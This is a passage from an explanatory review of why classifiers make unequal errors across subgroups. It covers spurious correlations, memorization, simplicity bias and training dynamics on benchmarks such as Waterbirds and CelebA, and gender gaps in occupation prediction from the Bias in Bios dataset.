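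Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, but among those whose notes concerned cancer, the prediction error was 25% for Black patients and 12% for Hispanic patients. The learning curves suggested that more notes would not help much for cancer patients, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed histories. The dataset had only 832 Hispanic patients, so the exact size of the cancer gap is uncertain.

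### Changing one cause at a time

Real datasets mix these causes, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, built an artificial dataset, the teacher-mixture model, in which they could vary the causes. The inputs form two overlapping Gaussian clouds in many dimensions, one per subgroup. A linear rule for each subgroup, called a teacher, assigns the labels. A single linear classifier then learns from both subgroups by ERM.

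The researchers varied each subgroup's share of the data, the variance of each cloud, the similarity of the two rules, the correlation between subgroup and label, and the number of examples per input dimension. They calculated each subgroup's accuracy with a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and simulations matched the results. They mainly measured the ratio of the two accuracies and counted a ratio below 0.8 as a serious gap.

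In the experiments below, there were half as many training examples as dimensions.

| Rules | Correlation | Shares of the data | Variances | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | None | Unequal | Equal | Equal |
| Identical | Present | Unequal | Equal | Lower in the smaller subgroup |
| Different | Present | Unequal | Equal | Lower in the smaller subgroup |
| Identical | Present | Equal | Unequal | Lower in the subgroup with more variance |

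The first row shows that having few examples of a subgroup does no harm if the classifier can learn everything it needs from the other subgroup. In the second row, the classifier could in principle learn the shared rule perfectly, but with little data it overfits to the larger subgroup. More data shrinks this gap, but it doesn't fix the gap that arises when the subgroups follow different rules, because no single linear classifier can be right for both.

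With equal shares and equal variances, the two subgroups had the same accuracy even when the correlation was present. This does not show that joint training treated them alike, because subgroups with equal accuracy can still have large and opposite differences in error rates, as in the X-ray table.

The experiment on variance also changes more than one thing, because the base rate of the first subgroup depends on the variance. In this model the base rate is Φ(m/√Δ), where m is now the strength of the correlation and Δ is the variance of the cloud. At the value used, m = 0.5, the base rate is 76% for a variance of 0.5 and 64% for a variance of 2. Labels are therefore more imbalanced at low variance, which makes them easier to guess. This may explain some of the advantage that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues attribute to low variance.

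They found a similar gap in real photographs after removing the correlation. They took 20,000 images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and trained a linear classifier on features from a pre-trained network to predict wavy hair. The subgroups were people with and without lipstick, and the researchers discarded images until both had the same share of wavy hair. The subgroup with fewer training images tended to have the higher error. In the teacher-mixture model, unequal subgroup sizes alone would not cause this gap, so the two subgroups probably also differed in their variance or in how their features related to wavy hair.

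In text, the best decision rule can differ between subgroups, since a phrase can be friendly in one dialect and insulting in another. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) shows that the accuracy gap is at most the sum of three terms: the noise in the two subgroups, the distance between their input distributions, and the difference between their best decision rules. If there is little noise and the inputs are similar, a large gap must therefore come from different rules.

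Training a separate classifier for each subgroup leaves each classifier with less data. In the teacher-mixture model, with 10% of examples in the smaller subgroup, separate training lowered that subgroup's accuracy whenever the rules were similar enough and the dataset was not very small. Chen and colleagues also found that separate classifiers raised the error in both subgroups on real data.

### When one subgroup has a harder task

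*Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (Claucich, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) studied how the difficulty of a subgroup's task interacts with the subgroup's share of the data. The labels were kept balanced, which rules out the correlation as an explanation for any gap. In the artificial data, "male" and "female" examples came from Gaussian clusters with the same spread. The
researchers made the female task harder either by flipping up to 50% of the female training labels or by rotating the female decision boundary by up to 45 degrees. They varied the male share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

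With no flipped labels, an even split gave the smallest gap. As more labels were flipped, the best training set contained more female examples, and the split with the smallest gap also had the highest overall accuracy. With 25% of female labels flipped, the even split had a gap 1.3 points smaller than a split of 20% male to 80% female. With 40% flipped, the 20–80 split had the smaller gap, by 10.6 points.

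This does not contradict the rule that more data cannot reduce noise, because the test labels must have been largely clean. Both subgroups reached accuracies above 70%, which would be impossible for the female subgroup if 40% of its test labels were also randomly flipped. Random mistakes in the training labels make the learned boundary less stable, so they act as variance, and more examples average them out. Label errors that follow a pattern would not average out.

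The researchers then fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network pre-trained on a large photo collection, on two real tasks. The first was identifying blond hair in CelebA, with 4,350 images for each combination of sex and hair label (blond or not). After training on an even split of men and women, the model was still less accurate for men. Changing the split to 80% men and 20% women reduced the gap by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.45 points. The second task was detecting lung opacity in the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert. There, the gap after training on an even split was small, and the best split was 40% men and 60% women.

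In the real tasks, Claucich and colleagues defined the harder subgroup as the one that did worse after balanced training. They acknowledge that the difference might instead come from how varied each subgroup's images are, or from the choice of model. Their results show that gaps can exist without a correlation and that an even split does not always minimize them. The results do not establish why blond hair was harder to recognize in men.

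### Telling the causes apart

The first check is whether the gap is larger than chance would likely produce. Chen and colleagues use a z-test, which divides the gap by its standard error. If a classifier misses 30 of 100 diseased patients in one subgroup and 40 of 100 in the other, the standard error is about 6.7 percentage points and z is 1.5, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The same miss rates would reach the threshold with about 175 diseased patients in each subgroup.

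The direction of the error-rate gaps is another clue that is easy to check. In the simple correlation model, the subgroup with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives. A harder task or a shortage of examples would more often raise both error rates in the same subgroup. In census data that Chen and colleagues used to predict high incomes, 30% of men and about 10% of women had high incomes. The false-positive rate was 11% for men and 3% for women, and the false-negative rate was 39% for men and 45% for women. This is the pattern a correlation produces, although the difference in false-negative rates was within the margin of error. Differences in severity can produce the same pattern, so it is not conclusive.

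Reweighting the test data can separate some causes without retraining. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) compares a subgroup's performance with that of the whole population after weighting the population to match the subgroup's labels, inputs or predicted scores. In the earlier example with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.76, two equally large subgroups would have a combined accuracy of 0.78. Weighting the population to a base rate of 0.3 lowers this to 0.76, the same as the second subgroup's accuracy, so base rates explain the whole difference.

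If matching the inputs across subgroups removes the gap, one subgroup may have more inputs that are hard to classify in either. If a gap remains, the link between inputs and labels probably differs between the subgroups. This test requires inputs that occur in both subgroups. When images from two scanners barely overlap, for example, matching the inputs can appear to explain a gap whatever its cause.

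To check the invariance condition, researchers can measure the total variation distance between the subgroups' representations separately for each label. Small samples inflate the estimate, so it is best compared with the estimate for random splits of the same size. In a test with handwritten digits, Alloula and colleagues found that the representations of red and green digits were about as far apart as those of random groups, while those of digits above and below five were about twice as far apart. A small distance rules out a large gap in error rates, but a large distance doesn't mean there is one.

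The remaining tests require retraining. Researchers can estimate the variance in each subgroup by training on random subsets of the data and measuring how much the predictions change. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that noise and bias are harder to measure because they are defined relative to the best possible classifier, which researchers usually do not have. Averaging networks that differ only in their random starting point offers a partial check. Claucich and colleagues found that averaging 20 networks raised accuracy on CelebA by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 points for women, so about 0.8 points of the gap came from the random starting point.

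Learning curves can show whether more data would reduce a gap. Chen and colleagues train on subsets of increasing size and fit each subgroup's error with αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training examples and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. For the income task, the gap in false-negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The fitted curves predict that, with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 points in false-negative rates and 8 points in false-positive rates would remain. The false-positive gap was already about 8 points, so more data of the same kind would probably not reduce it.

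These extrapolations can be badly wrong. For the book reviews, the fitted curves implied an error of about 0.001 with unlimited data, which is hard to believe because it would mean predicting a reviewer's rating almost perfectly. Experiments that change the model or its inputs give more direct evidence about what remains. If a more flexible model narrows the gap, bias was probably part of the cause. If new variables narrow it, the original inputs were less informative for one subgroup. In the income data, for example, the classifier missed 41% of high-earning women in managerial jobs but only 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing that job category more finely.

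## What makes a fine-tuned network rely on the attribute?

In many tasks, a network can predict nearly every label from the core feature alone. A duck, for example, is as recognizable in front of a forest as on a lake. Yet ordinary fine-tuning often produces classifiers that rely on the background. The main explanations concern memorization, the simplicity of the spurious feature and the order in which a network learns. Researchers have tested them mostly on the same few datasets.

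### A gap that appears on new examples

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds in 2019 by combining photographs of birds with backgrounds from another collection. The label is waterbird or landbird and the attribute is the background, which is water for most waterbirds. In their version of CelebA, the label is blond or dark hair and the attribute is sex. In MultiNLI, the classifier decides whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The attribute is the presence of a negation word such as "never" or "nothing", which many of the contradictions contain. MultiNLI has six cells because each of its three labels can occur with or without a negation word.

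They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the images and BERT on the text until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Smallest cell | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% | 99.9% |
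| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% | 99.9% |

The networks classified nearly every training example correctly, including those in the smallest cells. The gap therefore arose because what they had learned about the minority examples did not generalize to new ones.

That description fits only fully trained networks. The same paper also reports results for ordinary training with few passes through the data, and with a strong penalty on large weights. Average test accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 95.8% on both image tasks, but the worst cell had low accuracy even on the training data.

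| Ordinary training | Waterbirds, worst cell (training / test) | CelebA, worst cell (training / test) |
|---|---|---|
| Until the data are fitted | 100.0% / 60.0% | 99.9% / 41.1% |
| Few passes | 7.1% / 6.7% | 14.2% / 25.0% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% / 21.3% | 40.4% / 37.8% |

A network that cannot fit all the training data fits the minority cells poorly, because they contribute little to the average loss. This is the trade-off from the simple Gaussian model. It does not explain why networks that do fit all the training data rely on the attribute, since those networks make no training errors.

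All three benchmarks are still in standard use. Park and colleagues used them in late 2025, again with ResNet-50 and BERT. But results for ordinary training (ERM) vary a lot between papers. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0% in the table above, 72.6% in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024), and 35.7% for the network in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025). A ten-point gain over ERM may therefore only reflect a weak baseline. The best specialized methods compared in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* reach about 90% on Waterbirds and CelebA but only 75% on MultiNLI. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) points out that Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels.

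### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues proposed in their 2020 paper on large models that a network relies on the spurious feature when doing so leaves it fewer examples to memorize.

A network with far more parameters than training examples can reach zero training error in many ways. It could use the spurious feature for the majority cells and memorize the minority examples one by one. Or it could use the core feature everywhere and memorize the examples on which that feature is misleading. Take 1,000 training examples and the core feature from the simple model with m = 1, which gives the wrong answer 15.9% of the time. Using it leaves about 159 examples to memorize, whatever the correlation. Using the attribute leaves 200 if 80% of examples follow the correlation, but only 50 if 95% do. If training favors the solution with less to memorize, it should pick the core feature at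 80% and the attribute at 95%. (The count is rough, since an example that the classifier gets right only narrowly also takes some memorizing.)

The proof uses a linear classifier whose input contains one core value, one spurious value and very many noise values. With so many noise values, the noise patterns of any two examples are nearly perpendicular, so adding a multiple of one example's pattern to the weights shifts that example's score and hardly affects any other. Memorizing an example here means shifting its score in this way.

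Each memorized example makes the weights larger. If logistic regression can fit its training data perfectly, then with enough training it converges to the direction of the smallest weights that classify every example correctly with a margin of at least 1. A classifier that uses the spurious feature can do this with weights whose squared size is at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of minority examples, while one that uses the core feature needs a squared size of at least a multiple of the total number of examples. When the minority cells are small enough, the spurious solution is smaller, and training ends up close to it.

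The resulting theorem covers an extreme case in which at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the correlation and the spurious feature has almost no noise. A large enough model then has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. In a closely related setting, a model trained without the noise values and with equal total weight on each cell has a worst-group error below one quarter.

Simulations covered milder conditions. The researchers drew 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority cells, with a spurious feature much clearer than the core one. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a fairly small model, and it leveled off at around 55% as the model grew. They then varied the two quantities that the argument depends on:

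- **Majority share.** The larger the share, the more the added parameters hurt. With cells of equal size, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small model.
- **Relative informativeness.** This is the noise variance of the core feature divided by that of the spurious feature. Added parameters did harm only when the ratio was about 1 or more, that is, when the spurious feature was at least as clear as the core one.

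When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with pure noise, the largest models did best.

On CelebA, the narrowest ResNet-10, with a width of 1, had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. As the width increased to 96, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose to over 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while models that fitted all the training data had at least 42.4%.

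These experiments weighted the loss so that every cell counted equally. This correction works on a small network but stops working on one that can memorize its training examples. Under the ordinary loss, the worst-group error was high at every size, so using a small network is not enough to prevent it.

Bayat and colleagues argue that a spurious correlation is harmful in combination with memorization. In their toy example, 90% of the training examples follow the correlation, and the spurious feature is five times larger than the core one. Without noise specific to each example, the classifier first learns the spurious feature, then shifts toward the core feature to fit the minority examples that don't follow the correlation, until it classifies both groups correctly. With such noise, it memorizes the minority examples instead, and the loss goes to zero before the classifier has to learn the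 core feature.

This works because the core feature in the toy example separates the labels without error. When the core feature was noisy, the ideal classifier in the simple model relied on the attribute without memorizing anything. The strong-penalty results on Waterbirds are also hard to reconcile with the claim. The penalty kept the network from memorizing, since it classified only 35.7% of the worst cell correctly in training, yet worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%.

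You et al. looked for memorization in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds by zeroing the one to three channels with the largest gradient for a given cell. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points in the minority cells and by at most about 2 points in the majority cells, while test accuracy in the minority cells stayed fairly stable. Memorization would produce this pattern, because the channels involved would matter for the training examples but not for new ones.

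In training, the network correctly classified 97.3% of landbirds on land and 47.8% of landbirds on water. On new images, it classified 97.0% and 35.7% correctly. About 50 points of the 61-point gap on new images were therefore already present in training, which leaves about 12 points that memorization could explain. Memorization's share would be much larger in a network that fits all its training images.

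### Why simple features come first

In practice, a blue background is much easier to learn than the shape of a beak, although the two features are assumed to be equally easy in the memorization argument. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, or in place of them, which is called simplicity bias.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each image. One class always paired a 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to classify every image. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change their predictions. Larger networks, regularization and averaging several networks did not change this reliance on the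 digit.

Simplicity and correlation strength can offset each other. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a linear model receives a core input of size c and a spurious input of size s, which agrees with the label with probability p. The spurious feature dominates early learning if

s × (2p − 1) > c.

The left side is the average product of the spurious input and the label, and the right side is the same average for the core input. When the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its average. The spurious input must be 1.1 times as large as the core input at p = 0.95, 1.7 times as large at p = 0.8, and five times as large at p = 0.6.

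*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) defines "simple" more generally, by treating learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to correct its predictions. Suppose a rule based on the core feature takes 10,000 more bits to describe than one based on the background, and the core feature is always right. If 95% of examples follow the correlation, the background rule needs 0.29 extra bits per label, so the core rule gives the shorter description after about 35,000 examples. If 99% follow it, the background rule needs only 0.08 extra bits per label, and the core rule takes about 124,000 examples to become shorter.

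In this account, more data therefore helps only up to a point. With enough examples, a network can benefit from learning complicated cues that reveal where an image came from, and these can also fail in a new setting. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with two spurious features, a color and a pattern of pixels in the margin. As the training set grew, the networks moved between features in the calculated order.

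Some real benchmarks fit the pattern too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that ordinary training did less damage when the attribute was complex, such as sex in CelebA. But CelebA still had the lowest worst-group accuracy of the three benchmarks in 2019, so simplicity cannot be the only factor.

The bias also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer optimizer that learns features at more even rates, on recognizing digits in images with a spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, SGD relied on it and Muon did better.

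### How reliance changes during training

In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solved a model of training exactly, which lets us track reliance on the attribute over time. They used the teacher-mixture model of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, in which each subgroup has its own Gaussian cloud of inputs and its own linear rule for labels. A linear classifier learns from this data by SGD on squared error and sees each example once. Time is the number of examples seen divided by the number of input dimensions.

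For the spurious-correlation case they gave both subgroups the same rule, size and variance. The direction between the two clouds' centers reveals the subgroup and also predicts the label to some extent. The classifier aligns with this direction on the timescale

1 / (η(v + Δ)),

where η sets the learning rate, v is the squared distance of each cloud from the midpoint (divided by the number of dimensions) and Δ is the variance within a cloud. It aligns with the true rule on the timescale

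1 / (ηΔ).

In the paper's example, v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, which gives learning times of 0.12 and 20. With 1,000 input dimensions, the classifier would learn the spurious direction after about 120 examples and the true rule after about 20,000. The spurious direction alone classifies 90% of examples correctly, so early in training the classifier looks accurate while relying almost entirely on that direction. The ratio of the two times is 1 + v/Δ, here 161, so reliance lasts longest when subgroups lie far apart relative to their spread.

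When the subgroups also differ in size, variance and rule, training has three phases. In one example, subgroup 1 is 75% of the data with a variance of 0.1, and subgroup 2 is 25% with a variance of 0.5.

| Phase | What matters most | Subgroup with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Uneven labels within a subgroup, and its size | 1 |
| Middle | Variance within a subgroup | 2 |
| Late | Share of the data × standard deviation | 1 (0.24 against 0.18) |

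Early in training, the classifier learns the direction between the subgroups' centers, which favors a large, compact subgroup whose members mostly have the same label. Inputs with more variance then produce larger updates, so the more varied subgroup catches up. The subgroups' relative sizes become decisive only at the end, when the classifier has to compromise between two rules. The same training run can therefore favor either subgroup, depending on when it stops.

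Small networks behaved similarly. The researchers trained a two-layer network to detect whether a digit had been rotated, with low digits as one subgroup and high digits as the other, and used image brightness as a proxy for variance. A bright subgroup with 10% of the data did better at first and worse later. These comparisons use each subgroup's loss or accuracy, so they could miss opposite differences in error rates.

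In this model the reliance is temporary, but *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* shows when it can last. In that paper's setup, the core feature is the XOR of two bits, so the label depends on whether they differ, and neither bit is informative alone. The spurious feature is a third bit, which a two-layer network can use directly, while it has to combine the first two.

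The weights on both features initially grow by a similar factor at each step, but those on the spurious feature get a much larger head start. The network soon classifies the majority examples correctly and with confidence, so they produce almost no gradient and contribute little to learning the core feature as well. If the minority share shrinks faster than one over the logarithm of the number of dimensions, accuracy goes to 100% in the majority cells and 0% in the minority cells. This happens within the amount of training that would have been enough to learn XOR without the third bit.

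The core feature can recover when the minority share, λ, is fixed. The paper analyzes a simplified single neuron in which the evidence from the spurious bit settles at L = ln((1 − λ)/λ), the same weight of evidence that the ideal classifier in the simple model gives to the attribute. The core feature then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)L until it overtakes the spurious bit. The table shows how long this takes from a starting weight of 0.01, measured in steps multiplied by the learning rate.

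| Minority share λ | Growth rate of the core feature | Time until it overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | 11 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 404 |

There is no proof yet for the real network, in which many neurons interact. In simulations with a large enough minority share, some neurons switched to XOR while others kept the spurious bit.

The benchmark results are consistent with the order of learning. On Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy rose from 6.7% after a few passes to 60.0% at the end of training. On CelebA it rose from 25.0% to 41.1%, and on MultiNLI it barely changed, from 66.0% to 65.7%.

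### Penalties on large weights, including hidden ones

Bombari and Mondelli's regression model relied on the spurious feature only under a penalty on large weights, an effect they connect to simplicity bias. If the spurious feature varies strongly along a few directions in the input, small weights on those directions have a large effect on the output. A core feature that varies weakly along many directions needs larger weights to produce the same output, so it incurs a larger penalty.

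They measure the simplicity of the spurious feature by the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction where the feature varies most. To test the effect of simplicity, they took 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks and whitened the backgrounds to different degrees, spreading the variance more evenly across directions. The more they whitened the backgrounds, the less the model relied on them. The test loss on similar photographs rose, because a blue background helps the model recognize boats as long as boats are usually at sea.

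This predicts that a stronger penalty should hurt performance on the minority cells, at least until it is strong enough to shrink the model's output toward zero. The 2019 results on Waterbirds and CelebA are consistent with this, though regression theory does not directly apply to a fine-tuned ResNet-50.

Two-layer networks, unlike linear regression, rely on the spurious feature even with the penalty set to almost zero. Bombari and Mondelli explain this with a network whose first layer is random and fixed. When it is much wider than the number of training examples, its predictions match those of linear regression with a penalty of

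c × (number of input dimensions) / (number of training examples),

where c depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each unit. The network thus has a penalty that nobody put there. For 800 input dimensions and 2,000 examples, it was about 0.05 with the common tanh function and 0.005 with a nearly linear one. Only the tanh network showed clear reliance on the spurious feature.

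This hidden penalty does not depend on the network's width, so making a very wide network wider should not increase its reliance on the attribute. This resembles the leveling-off in the memorization simulations. Doubling the number of training examples, however, halves the penalty.

### Do larger pre-trained models rely less on the attribute?

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that larger networks never did worse on the worst group under ordinary training, unlike the models whose CelebA error rose with width. Larger pre-trained networks had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, with a drop of about 18% on Waterbirds from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. Size made little difference on CelebA, and networks trained from scratch did not improve with size on any task.

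The two findings are compatible. The 2020 experiments weighted the cells equally, which gave small networks a low worst-group error that could rise with size. Under the ordinary loss, small networks already have a high worst-group error, so increasing their size cannot raise it much.

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters. Larger models had higher worst-group accuracy when the training data were suitably balanced between the labels. The gains reached 12 points for models that fitted all the training data and 40 points for models that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable kind, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as model size increased.

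More recent evidence covers much larger models, mostly without fine-tuning. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. These models classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and need no task-specific training. The second benchmark, UrbanCars, has two spurious attributes: the background and another object in the picture. The table gives rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1.

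| | Accuracy on ImageNet (general recognition) | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of pre-training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are often pre-trained on more data, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model was 2.6 points better on ImageNet, 0.6 points worse on the worst cell of CelebA and 4.2 points worse on the worst cell of UrbanCars. The UrbanCars result varied greatly, with the larger model better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so it is better read as a lack of benefit than as harm.

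The choice of pre-training data seems to matter more. Models pre-trained on one filtered dataset of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst cell of UrbanCars, against 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to filtering alone, but the averages also cover different architectures. On CelebA, models pre-trained on the best dataset averaged 86.2% on the worst cell without any fine-tuning, against 41.1% for the fine-tuned ResNet-50. The models differ too much for a clean comparison, but pre-training clearly does not produce the CelebA gap in every network.

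Chat-style models that answer questions about images also rely on spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them, including the best available at the time, and found that they did so frequently. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with kinds of correlation that were not in those examples, but it somewhat lowered overall performance.

### Where the accounts disagree

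Researchers disagree about whether a network must be able to memorize training examples before it relies on a shortcut. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues that it need not. In its linear task, the core feature determines the label completely, so the shortcut adds no information. The trained model still depends more on the shortcut, even without more parameters than examples, because training favors the largest margin. Bayat and colleagues reach the opposite result for a classifier whose only inputs are a core feature and a spurious one. The results probably differ because of what else the input contains. If both features are free of noise and the training set has minority examples, any weight on the spurious feature reduces the margin of those examples, so the largest margin needs only the core feature. This changes if other inputs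 can restore the lost margin, and there need not be enough of them to memorize the whole dataset.

The accounts also differ on the effect of longer training. In *Bias in Motion* and in the XOR simulations with enough minority examples, more training reduces reliance, but both use fresh examples throughout, whereas fine-tuning repeats the same examples many times. LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on a dataset of toxic comments collapsed over a long run when they drew examples of the rarer label more often. They attribute this to overfitting to the smallest cell, whose examples the network saw repeatedly. Longer training probably helps while the network is still learning something general from the minority examples, and stops helping once it has memorized them.

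It is also unclear whether a network that relies on the spurious feature has failed to learn the core one or has learned it but does not use it. The XOR theorem describes a failure to learn the core feature when the correlation is extreme. With a weaker correlation, the simulated network developed separate groups of neurons for the two features. Earlier work on images that join a digit with a photograph of a car or truck had found no sign that networks attended to the photograph. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* examined the dominant components of networks trained on these images and found that the networks generally do pick up the photograph as well. If that holds for fine-tuned networks, changing the last layer may be enough to make them use the core feature.

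## How closely do gaps follow the correlation in real tasks?

If a correlation between attribute and label causes unequal errors, stronger correlations should go with larger gaps, a pattern medical researchers call a dose-response relation. Waterbirds and CelebA are poor tests of this because each has a single main correlation. A task with many labels is more useful because the attribute can be strongly correlated with some labels and barely correlated with others, while the classifier and training data stay the same.

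### Predicting occupations from biographies

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues extracted 397,340 English biographies from a public archive of web pages. Each biography began with a sentence naming the person's occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers removed that sentence and trained classifiers to choose among 28 occupations from the remaining text. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns and recorded it only as man or woman. Women make up 10% of the rappers in the dataset and 93% of the dietitians.

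All three classifiers were simpler than today's transformers. For each occupation, the researchers measured

gap = true-positive rate for women − true-positive rate for men,

where the true-positive rate is the share of people in the occupation whom the classifier assigns to it. They then correlated the 28 gaps with the share of women in each occupation, first with names and pronouns in the text and then without them.

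| Classifier | With names and pronouns | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the words in the text | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression on averaged word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The share of women accounts for about 72% of the variation in the gap across occupations when the correlation is 0.85, and about 55% when it is 0.74.

The share of women in an occupation can be converted into the difference in base rates. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* randomly sampled 30,000 of these biographies in 2026, of which 46.1% were about women. Because 14.6% of the surgeons are women, a woman in the dataset is about a fifth as likely as a man to be a surgeon. The neutral point, where gender carries no information about an occupation, is therefore 46% women, not 50%.

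### How a classifier compounds an imbalance

The word-based classifier recognized 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. Among 1,000 surgeons, 146 are women and 854 are men. At those recognition rates, the classifier finds about 80 of the women and 606 of the men, so women are 11.6% of the surgeons it finds, compared with 14.6% of all 1,000.

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the underrepresented gender also has the lower true-positive rate. The ratio of women to men among the people found is

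(ratio of women to men in the occupation) × (women's true-positive rate / men's true-positive rate).

For surgeons, this is 0.171 × 0.768 = 0.131.

The effect accumulates if one classifier's output becomes the next one's pool of candidates. With the two rates fixed, women would be about 4% of the surgeons after five rounds and 1% after ten. The researchers' own simulation used the recurrent network and let the gap change with the share of women, and the imbalances again grew each round. In that simulation, nobody enters the pool from outside and only correctly recognized people stay in it. Real recruiting is less closed, and recruiters would also see people the classifier had wrongly labeled as surgeons.

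### Why deleting the pronouns was not enough

Names and pronouns affect the predictions. When the researchers removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she", the predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-based classifier, 12.2% with averaged embeddings and 4.6% with the recurrent network. Deleting these words before training reduced the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly the same, but large gaps remained in some occupations.

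The biographies still reveal gender after names and pronouns are removed. The researchers drew equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations and trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. The word-based classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The biographies of men and women in the same occupation therefore differ, which violates the condition that guarantees equal error rates.

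Some of the difference comes from words that stand in for the pronouns. The words that revealed gender most were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The recurrent network gave more weight to "women" in predicting occupations when it was trained without pronouns. It also gave the word some weight in occupations with almost no gap, so using gender information does not always produce a gap.

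Men and women may also have different specialties within an occupation, or describe the same work differently. Removing words cannot distinguish these explanations from a learned association with gender.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, compared the observed gap between real men and women with the gap that appears when only the gendered words in their biographies change. In fine-tuned BERT and ALBERT models, the gap from changing the words was closer to zero than the observed gap for nearly every occupation. For a few, such as DJ and pastor, the two gaps had opposite signs in one of the models. In a simpler word-based model, the researchers set the weight of every gendered word to zero. Swapping those words then had no effect, but most occupations still had an observed gap.

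### From fine-tuned transformers to prompted models

The relation also holds for transformers. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, and found a correlation of 0.76 between the gap and the share of women. Removing names and gendered words lowered the correlation only to 0.70. Both figures are close to the 2019 results, although RoBERTa is much more capable than the models used then.

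Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, tested how stable such gaps are by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 200 random samples of the biographies, 50 at each of four sizes. In some samples of 10,000 or 20,000 biographies, the gap for surgeons was the reverse of its usual direction. A sample of 10,000 contains only about 51 female surgeons, about 15 of them in the test set, so the standard error of the true-positive rate for female surgeons is roughly 13 percentage points.

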